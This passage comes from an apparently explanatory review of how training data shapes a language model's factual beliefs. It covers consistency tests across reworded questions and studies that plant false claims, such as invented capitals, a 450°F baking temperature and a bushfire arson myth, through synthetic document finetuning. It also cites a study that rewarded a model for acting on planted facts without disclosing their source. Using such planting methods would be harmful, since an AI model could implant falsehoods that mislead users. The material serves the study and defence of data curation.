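In principle, a model could learn from the first kind of training that the claim appears only in documents with a warning. But if every document about Sheeran's gold medal has a warning, the model can predict the text equally well by learning that he won. Source labels are different because the training text includes blogs and hospitals that disagree about coughing, and the model can predict both better by using the label. Warnings might therefore work better if the training text also contained unmarked documents with the true answer. That is conjecture, as is Penman's suggestion that a short warning carries too little weight next to a long document.

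The experiments also differ in other ways that could explain the results.

| | Warnings | Correction pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Format** | Long false documents with a notice | A false claim followed by its correction |
| **Dose** | Thousands of documents about one claim in the longer runs | 1,611 claims, 5% of the examples |
| **Falsehoods** | Mostly invented for the experiment | Real claims that fact-checkers had rejected |
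| **Test** | Questions about the planted claim | New false claims and TruthfulQA |

The amount of exposure could matter a great deal. Slocum and colleagues found that a false claim typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, far more exposure than a single correction pair provides. The real myths were also easier to reject because the models had probably read rebuttals of many of them during pretraining, while no rebuttals existed for claims about an invented dentist. A general tendency to say "false" would also raise the rejection rate for new claims, even if the model had learned nothing about the particular claims in its training.

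Penman's simpler method provides the best evidence that format matters. It used the same false documents, in the same quantity, as the runs without warnings, and tested the model on the same claims. The main addition was practice at giving the right kind of answer, which raised the rejection rate from 22% to 95% for the Sheeran claim and from 30% to 100% for the dentist claim. The evidence covers only two claims and one model, but it shows that a model can still answer correctly after training on a large amount of false text.

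A developer who keeps pages that repeat the coughing myth could therefore add questions and answers that reject it, instead of relying on a notice at the top of each page. Notices may still help when a chatbot looks pages up. Penman notes that models easily follow a warning when it is in the prompt with the document.

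## Measuring whether a model gives the same true answer to every rephrasing

A correction that works for one wording of a question may fail for another. For example, a chatbot might deny that coughing stops a heart attack but still recommend coughing to someone who asks about "cough CPR". Researchers test for such inconsistencies by asking a trained model the same question in many wordings and comparing the answers. They don't need the training text, so they can test commercial chatbots as well as open models.

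### The procedure

A test of this kind has six steps:

1. Choose a fact with a single correct answer that doesn't change over time, such as the capital of Australia.
2. Write several rewordings of the question, by hand or with a language model.
3. Check that every rewording keeps the meaning, and discard those that don't.
4. Put each wording to the model in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
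5. Decide which answers match. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney" look different but name the same city.
6. Score how often the answers match one another and how often they are true.

Here is an invented result for five rewordings:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra (A) |
| Which city is Australia's capital? | Canberra (A) |
| Name the capital city of Australia. | Canberra (A) |
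| Australia has which city as its capital? | Sydney (B) |
| Which city serves as the Australian capital? | Melbourne (C) |

The most common consistency score is pairwise agreement, the share of all possible pairs of answers that match. Five answers form ten pairs, and only the three pairs among the Canberra answers match. If n is the number of answers and n_k the number that give answer k, then

agreement = sum over k of n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

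which is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 3/10 here. The next table adds four other scores, and compares this model with one that says "Sydney" all five times.

| Score | A, A, A, B, C | B, B, B, B, B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 3 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Majority share (most common answer) | 3 in 5 | 5 in 5 |
| Accuracy | 3 in 5 | 0 in 5 |
| Right on every wording | 0 | 0 |
| Right on at least one wording | 1 | 0 |

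A model that gives the same wrong answer to every rephrasing scores higher on agreement and majority share than one that is usually right, so a tester has to report accuracy together with consistency.

Answering every wording of a question correctly requires both truth and consistency, but a model's score on this measure tends to fall as the tester adds wordings. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly would be right on all of them 59% of the time with five wordings, and 35% of the time with ten. A score that requires only one correct answer tends to rise with more wordings. On a yes-or-no question such as the one about coughing, a model that guesses at random has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five tries.

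Small differences in how a match is defined can also change the measured agreement. If the tester grades answers only as right or wrong, "Sydney" and "Melbourne" count as a match because both are wrong, and agreement in the example rises from 3 in 10 to 4 in 10.

### ParaRel

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early large test of this kind. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as who owns a company or where a person was born. The researchers gave models sentences like "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" and checked whether the models filled both blanks with the same television network. They tested BERT and similar models, which predate today's chatbots and fill in missing words. To make the task easier, they limited the models to a list of possible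 answers.

The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs of rephrasings. It got 48.1% of facts right in their standard wording, but only 29.5% right in every wording. Elazar and colleagues compared the models with a program that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact. That program was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

They suggest that training data explains why BERT did better than newer models. BERT learned mainly from Wikipedia, while RoBERTa, a later model, also learned from many other texts that may have contradicted Wikipedia. If so, curation could improve consistency as well as accuracy. However, their results offer little support for this explanation. A version of RoBERTa trained only on Wikipedia and books was right on every wording of a question slightly more often than the standard version (18.0% against 16.4%), but its answers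 to different wordings agreed with each other slightly less often (50.6% against 52.1%).

### Asking the same wording again

A chatbot can also contradict itself when a user repeats a question word for word, because it usually picks its words partly at random. *Semantic entropy*, a method from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues' *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), measures this kind of variation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the steps: sample several answers to one prompt, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. In its simplest form this is

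H = −(sum over k of p_k log p_k),

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If the answers A, A, A, B, C came from one wording asked five times, H would be about 0.95. With five identical answers it would be 0.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, such as the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 made up for Kalai. Like any test that only compares answers, it misses a myth that the model has learned well enough to repeat consistently. Because the question's wording stays fixed, it can also miss a model that always answers one wording correctly and another incorrectly.

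*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares how much a model's correctness varies when a question is repeated and when it is reworded. When Qwen-3 8B answered a TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of cases with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. Rewording had a larger effect than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for variation.

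In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) keep the question's wording the same and put a neutral sentence in front of it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they say that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They sample 30 answers with and without such sentences and measure how much the answers shift.

They tested whether consistent answers tend to be true by calculating how often a correct answer scores higher on consistency than an incorrect one. Chance would give 50%. On SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions, their method reached 82%, compared with 79% for repeating the question and 77% for rewording it. On a high school statistics exam, all three methods were close to chance, at 55% to 60%. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions on this exam that models consistently got wrong. Consistency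 is therefore a useful sign of truth for obscure facts, where a model that hasn't learned the answer tends to vary its guesses, but a poor one where models make the same mistake consistently.

### Results for chatbots

In the most detailed recent test, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to GPT-4.1, on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and two sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, reworded the questions. The researchers removed rewordings that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove those that changed its meaning. They turned off random sampling and sorted the answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted.

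Their main score is the *mismatch rate*, the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings. The table shows some of the TruthfulQA results.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority result | Mismatch rate | Questions with more than one kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
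| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 28.8% | 28.8% | 17.2% | 36.4% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% either way, but its result changed on nearly a quarter of the questions. Comparing only the averages would have hidden these changes, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

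Some mismatches involve no correct answer. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% but answered only 1.1% of the original questions correctly, and 0.6% by majority. At most 1.7 percentage points of the mismatches can therefore involve a correct answer. In the rest, the model went from giving a wrong answer to giving none, or the reverse. These mismatches still matter because a user may get "I don't know" or a confident error depending on how they phrase the question.

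Larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned step by step before answering. Faghih and colleagues also found that models that first got a question wrong often got it right in at least one other wording. They take this as evidence that the model has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it, since it is unlikely to guess a fact like the capital of France by luck. The argument is weaker for TruthfulQA, where many questions are about whether a popular belief is true, which is easier to guess.

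One way to try to use this hidden knowledge is to tell models to write their own rewordings of a question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers with this method. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer much less often. GPT-4.1 did better, gaining 2.4 percentage points in correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

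In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six tests, each in its original wording and five rewordings. On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on 70% to 85% of the questions. Rewording lowered most models' scores but barely changed their ranking, so a single wording may be enough to compare models even if it exaggerates how well they do.

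Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat an answer because they hardly understand the question. A simpler explanation is that some weak models may always choose the same option number, which would make them perfectly consistent whatever the question. Six of the weakest models had almost identical accuracy on every test, each close to 25%, as they would if they did this.

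Models may do better on the original wordings partly because they have seen them in training. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Faghih and colleagues found many cases where a model failed on the original question and succeeded on a rewording.

### Newer models and harder rewordings

Ordinary rewordings may be too easy for strong models. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write rewordings that keep the meaning but make other models answer incorrectly. For facts that a model had answered correctly, they then counted how often it failed on at least one of five such rewordings.

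| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.7% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.4% | 60.8% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 17.6% | 14.6% |

Rewordings from a smaller version of the writing model caused fewer failures, and GPT-5's lowest rate was 11.9%. These rates are worst cases, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer. GPT-5 failed on 6.2% of single rewordings on TruthfulQA. If each rewording had the same independent chance of causing a failure, at least one of five would do so for about 27% of the facts. The actual figure was 14.6%, which suggests that GPT-5's failures are concentrated on a smaller number of facts.

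*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a later model, GPT-5.4, on logic rather than facts about the world, rewording questions with changes such as double negatives and passive sentences. GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the original questions right but was consistent across all versions of a question only 86.6% of the time. A smaller version of the model was equally accurate on the original questions but was consistent 60.3% of the time, or 85.4% when it reasoned at length. No published test of reworded factual questions appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026.

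### Asking about related facts

A model may give the right answer to every wording because it has memorised one sentence. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore ask about neighbouring facts as well. One of their questions is which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The answer is Marcelo Viana, and the neighbouring questions cover related knowledge, such as other facts about him. The score is

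S = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m),

where p(target) is the share of correct answers to the main question, and p₁ to p_m are the shares for the m neighbouring questions. If a model is always right about the main fact and right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time on three neighbours, its score is (1 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.74. A single neighbour that the model never gets right lowers the score to 0.

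One study used 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context, such as other supposed AI agents that favoured a wrong answer, reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

They went on to test four models on facts that each had answered with perfect consistency. They compared the 35% of those facts with the highest neighbourhood scores to the 35% with the lowest. When other agents put pressure on the model, its accuracy fell less on the high-scoring facts:

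| Model | High neighbourhood score | Low neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | −16.0 points | −25.7 points |
| Qwen3 | −17.6 points | −28.8 points |
| Qwen3-Thinking | −11.3 points | −22.6 points |
| OLMo2 | −18.7 points | −28.3 points |

Having learned the surrounding facts seems to make a model's answer more stable, though the reason may instead be that some subjects are better represented in the training text. Changing an answer isn't always a fault, because a chatbot with outdated information should correct itself when a reliable document contradicts it. That is why Xu and colleagues used only facts that don't change over time.

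A test for misinformation needs neighbouring questions with known answers. Otherwise, a model that has learned a coherent falsehood could score well by answering consistently. Xu and colleagues' formula avoids this because it counts only correct answers.

### Rewordings that change the question

If a rewording changes the meaning of a question, a different answer may be correct, but the test wrongly counts it as an inconsistency. Replacing "nationality" with "ethnic background", for example, changes the right answer for a French citizen of Vietnamese descent. Even ParaRel, which experts checked by hand, treats "was born in" and "is native to" as equivalent, although people are not always native to the city they were born in.

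The change can be subtle. In an example from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a question asked which two terms describe the weather. A program reworded the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as a phrase about how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Both human reviewers objected that the question asked for terms, but the new option described them.

A checklist makes such reviews more reliable. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers had to reject a rewording if it flipped a negation, altered a number, name or relevant tense, reversed a comparison, or swapped subject and object. They also had to reject changes in modality, such as replacing "will" with "may". This rule is especially important for health myths, because "Can coughing ever help?" is about a much weaker claim than "Does coughing stop a heart attack?"

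Automatic checks let some faulty rewordings through. When Faghih and colleagues had people review about 1,250 pairs of questions, the reviewers agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test. Agreement was highest for TruthfulQA, at 98%. If the other 2% were all faulty and each question had eight rewordings, about 15% of questions would have at least one faulty rewording. GPT-4.1 gave more than one kind of result on 21% of TruthfulQA questions, so faulty rewordings could account for a good part of that. They should affect the mismatch rate less, because one faulty rewording out of eight rarely changes the majority.

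The researchers also repeated one of the mathematics tests with a stricter check, which required GPT-5 to approve each rewording as well. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose slightly for the smallest Qwen model, from 17.7% to 18.8%. It seems that weak models are inconsistent, but a sizeable share of the strongest models' apparent inconsistency may come from the test.

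The same problem affects GPT-5's results on the harder rewordings. Yu and colleagues counted a failure only if a judge model had accepted the rewording as equivalent. The judge accepted 87.5% of single rewordings on TruthfulQA, while people accepted 83% in a sample of 100. This 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as GPT-5's failure rate of 6.2%. Faulty rewordings may also be more common among the failures, because training rewarded the model that wrote them for any rewording that the judge accepted and that produced a wrong answer.

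Strict checks favour tidy sentences over the way people actually write. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) address this in *Say It Another Way* by modelling their rewordings on real user behaviour, then checking them for realism as well as meaning. A health test could include questions that contain spelling mistakes or a half-remembered version of the myth, as long as the correct answer stays the same.

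### Randomness and answer matching

Turning off random sampling doesn't make a model fully repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness developers add on purpose from randomness that comes from the computer system, which remains even at a temperature of zero. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, between 0.2% and 4.9% of repeated answers still switched between right and wrong with sampling off.

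A tester can ask each wording at least twice to separate the effect of rephrasing from changes that would have happened anyway. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses repeats to test whether the order of answer options affects the choices of ten recent models, including DeepSeek V4 and Grok 4.3. With sampling on, reversing the order changed significantly more answers than repeating the same prompt did in six models. In the other four, random variation hid an effect that was visible with sampling off.

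Matching the answers introduces further errors. A program that accepts only the exact word "Canberra" will reject "the city of Canberra", and so count a different format as a different answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from such rules. On a set of science questions, the ranking of open models under rigid matching varied greatly between prompts, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation rose to 0.92 when a language model judged the answers instead. Well-designed matching rules worked about as well as the judge.

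*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that testers still need to measure how sensitive a judge model is to its instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of answers under two equivalent sets of instructions. One model chose the same answer under both sets for eight of ten questions, and the other did so for seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the inconsistent choices show why Faghih and colleagues required at least three of four judges to agree on each grade.

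### Other languages and web search

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording, and a poor translation can change the question's meaning. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) tests for this by having native speakers check the translations and by replacing a model's own translations with reference versions. Translation quality had some effect but was not the main cause of inconsistent answers.

Differences between languages may instead reflect what people write in them. *Same question, different history* (2026) reports that models credit different people with the same invention depending on the language of the question. In Portuguese, they are more likely to name Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviation pioneer. Credit for such inventions is disputed, so a consistent answer isn't necessarily better. A model that explained the dispute in every language would serve users well. Answers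 to political questionnaires also shift with language and wording, but most of those questions have no true answer.

Web search adds another source of variation, because rewording a question can bring up different pages. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measures this with a small Llama model that looks up five Wikipedia passages per question. On average, only 27% to 52% of the distinct passages found for two rewordings appeared in both sets. Two searches that share three of their five passages would score 43%.

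When the researchers gave the model the same passages for every wording of a question, its consistency rose from 77.8% to 88.5% on one set of trivia questions and from 48.2% to 69.7% on a harder set that requires combining several facts. A developer checking whether curation has removed a myth should therefore run the test both with and without search.

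## Testing whether a model acts on the facts it states

A model might reject the coughing myth in every wording of the question and still recommend coughing when writing a first-aid leaflet. Or it might repeat the myth when asked about it but leave it out of the leaflet. Tests of reworded questions would miss both problems. To look for them, researchers train a model on a false claim and then give it tasks in which the claim matters.

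### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues, whose warnings on false documents mostly failed, ran those tests as part of a larger study of how thoroughly a model absorbs a planted claim. They call this *belief depth* and measure whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning to plant 24 false claims, usually one per model. For each claim, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including supporting details and consequences. A language model then listed kinds of documents that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised thousands of these documents. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data helped keep the trained model from bringing up the claim in unrelated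 conversations.

One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). To test whether a model used it, Slocum and colleagues asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of bakeries' maintenance costs, which depend on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fitted the true or the false temperature, and skipped unclear ones.

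The trained models used most of the claims in such tasks. When the total was fixed at 40,000 documents, making them more varied had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly increased the use of the claim in indirect ones. A myth that people retell in many settings may therefore influence more tasks than one they copy word for word, although these documents were all machine-written.

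The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. The models still kept most of the planted claims. By contrast, a model that had the claim only in its prompt used it in tasks but often gave it up under pressure, so a model that uses a claim can simply be following its prompt. Extra reasoning rarely helped. For example, one Qwen model noted that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

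For the internal test, they trained a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state to label statements true or false. It labelled most planted claims true and the facts those claims had replaced false. A stricter probe, trained partly on other planted claims, still labelled most of the claims being tested false. This probe may be responding to quirks of the artificial documents, so the result doesn't prove that the model rejects the claims.

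Results depended heavily on how plausible a claim was.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Withstood most challenges; the stricter probe missed every case |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Withstood most challenges; the stricter probe missed three of five |
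| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane | Withstood most challenges; the stricter probe caught it |
| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less use in tasks and less resistance; the stricter probe caught it |

The tests can give conflicting results for the same model. The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text.

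Other studies found that planted claims spread less. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe to measure how far Llama models treated the false baking instructions and 20 related statements as true, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the score rose by 0.53 for the instructions and 0.27 for the related statements. In a model with 8 billion, it rose by 0.38 for the instructions but fell by 0.02 for the related statements. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour in later tasks. Those documents dealt more with attitudes than with single facts such as an oven temperature, which may explain part of the difference.

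### The capital-city game

These tests need a judge to decide which version of a fact a piece of code or an estimate reflects. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, avoided this by using a fixed rule to turn a model's answers into a decision. They continued training eight open models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each chosen country. They trained control models on true statements in the same positions. None of the training text mentioned the game used in the test.

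Each round has a board of eight cities, including the true capital, the false one and six others. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. Every city on the board has its own pattern of correct answers, and the rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. A made-up board could have these patterns:

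| Question | Paris | Berlin | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two patterns differ on four questions, so a single wrong answer can't change the choice. The rule prefers Berlin to Paris if the model gives Berlin's answer to at least three of questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. If the model gives Paris's answers to questions 1 and 2 and Berlin's to 5 and 6, its answers differ from each of the three cities' patterns on two questions. The rule then uses the model's confidence in each answer to decide, and it may choose Rome.

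The direct test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the true and the false capital as the ending of a sentence. Across the eight models, the false capital was more probable in 95.8–100% of these comparisons. In the game, the models chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their controls did. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | False capital wins direct test | False choices in game, control | False choices in game, false training | Game accuracy, control | Game accuracy, false training |
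|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Most of the gap seems to come from the form of the question. When the smallest model had to pick from eight named capitals, it still favoured the false one 94.5% of the time. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false one on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for controls. The model had learned from the training sentences to complete a sentence about the capital, and this carried over only partly to judging a list. Rewording the question would probably not reveal this difference if every version asked for the capital's name.

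A tester who looked only for the planted answer would also miss more than half of Gemma's lost accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its share of false choices rose by only 10.3 points. In the remaining errors, it chose other cities, as with Rome in the example.

### Correct answers and changed decisions

The direct test can also miss damage altogether. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only 3 and 1.5 boards on average.

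Even where the verdict stayed the same, training had weakened the preference for the true capital. In the smaller model's passing cases, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one before training, but only about 16% more probable afterward. Measuring this margin, as Churina and colleagues did, would reveal the shift but not replace a test of decisions, because the margin did not reliably predict which countries' decisions would change.

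A false fact can also affect a model's answer when the model works in steps. One model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly gave Chile's currency as the Chilean peso, but when Tian and Rizoiu asked it to name the capital first, it answered "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 such questions to three models, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when asked to name the capital first, and once when asked for the answer alone. Only four of these questions passed all of the researchers' checks, so this can happen, but how often is uncertain. It could matter for chatbots that write out intermediate facts before they answer.

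### A story that outlasted its number

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a false claim that had circulated on Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences, and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

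The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions of those posts, or neutral text. The paper calls the model Qwen3.5 in its main text but lists Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters in its appendix. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers did three training runs with each kind of text, and each resulting model answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings.

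Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. The three runs on the false posts gave 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12. Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in response to the ten requests, out of 12, that didn't mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the false number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed eight of the assertions.

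To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model learned the arrest story from the posts' wording alone, even when the posts gave the correct number. A fact-checker who corrected only the number would have left the more persistent error in place.

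The researchers also asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, and checked whether each answer was above 50 and above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. As training on the false posts continued, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But wrong results on the threshold checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86, because many replies had changed to 133. At the end of training, models given neutral training also produced 68 wrong results, and models trained on corrected posts produced 48, so these small models often got the number wrong even without training on the false posts.

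Training on corrected posts mostly kept the arrest story out of the models' answers, but half of these models' 36 answers to the summary and briefing requests gave a wrong number of charges. When the prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of 12 answers from the models trained on false posts claimed there had been arson arrests. Supplying a reliable source with the question can suppress a learned falsehood, but doesn't remove the falsehood from the model.

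### Correcting a model afterwards

A developer who discovers a false fact in a finished model can try to correct it with further training. Tian and Rizoiu first trained on text that left out the affected countries, but the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. In one experiment, false statements had completely replaced the true ones in the training text of Qwen2.5-1.5B. After correction, the model ranked the true capital higher in 96.4–100% of comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had not been trained on the false statements scored 88.4% in the game after the same correction.

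After the correction, the models could no longer answer the questions about lists. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of those where it wasn't. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards. Even before the correction, they had picked the true capital 81–94% of the time. The correction had apparently damaged a skill that the false training had left mostly intact, and the experiments don't explain how.

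The outcome was better when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones. Correction brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and game accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 88.8% before. Some traces of the false training remained, as the corrected models used the false capital on 125 of 165 boards when told to, compared with 72 for corrected models with no false training. The better outcome could be a reason to keep true statements in the training text even where false ones are hard to remove, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

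The severe loss occurred in three runs of one small model. The researchers had planned nine combinations of models and kinds of facts, but six failed a preliminary test, and in two others the truthfully trained models also lost too much accuracy for a fair comparison.

### Larger models and earlier learning

These experiments planted only a few falsehoods, after pretraining, and most of the models were small. The falsehoods also made up a large share of the training data, with false statements about capitals accounting for about 35% of the training tokens in the two smallest Qwen models. A myth that appears throughout pretraining has more chances to become connected with other knowledge, so it might influence decisions more than "Berlin" did, but pretraining also includes more text that contradicts it.

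Answers and decisions may agree better in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models for probabilities and decisions about kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. A single number inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions well for the most capable models but poorly for weaker ones. These were uncertain questions without planted falsehoods, so the result doesn't show how a strong model would handle a myth it had learned.

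Strong models can still fail to act on what they know. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine work requests. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone but only 10.0% inside a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. Depending on the model, 19% to 90% of the claims it had corrected alone were ones it went along with inside a request. The requests discouraged unrequested comments, which explains some of the missing corrections, but users who want a short answer often write such instructions too.

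The same gap appears in simpler settings. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters move through a small maze. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

### Checking a curated model

A developer who has filtered or corrected text about coughing and heart attacks should therefore test the model with writing tasks as well as the direct question. The tasks shouldn't mention coughing, and could include a leaflet for people who live alone, an emergency plan for an office and the script of a first-aid app. Reviewers should look for any advice to cough, however the model words it. The bushfire results suggest scoring the central claim separately from details such as numbers.

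The tasks need a comparison model that receives the same amount of additional training without the change under test. Further training can harm a model even when all of the text is true. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.4% on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, before further training. It scored 73.3% after training on text that stated a true capital and 73.0% after training on text that stated a false one. Without the model trained on the true capital, a tester might have blamed the whole loss on the falsehood.

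Like the medical exams in Alber and colleagues' study, MMLU failed to detect a planted error. Another version of the model had learned that the spleen is on the right side of the body. It preferred the false answer in all 12 direct comparisons but answered both of MMLU's questions about the spleen's location correctly.

Developers should also keep the test tasks out of training. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) rewarded a model for acting on planted facts without mentioning that they came from its prompt. The model's scores rose on several tests of belief depth, but the researchers warn that training against one of these measures makes the results harder to trust. A developer who rewards a model for leaving coughing out of first-aid leaflets would need different tasks, such as the app script, to test whether the myth still affects its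 advice.

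## Training after pretraining, and its effect on accuracy and consistency

Tian and Rizoiu corrected their models with plain statements of the right fact, and in one case the correction damaged another skill. Developers more often correct a model during post-training, by training it on answers to questions. This can change which of several learned answers the model gives and whether it answers at all, but it is much less reliable for teaching the model new facts.

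### Checked answers, preferences and penalties

The most direct method is to train on checked answers. One version in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each request, such as "Give me a biography of George Washington."
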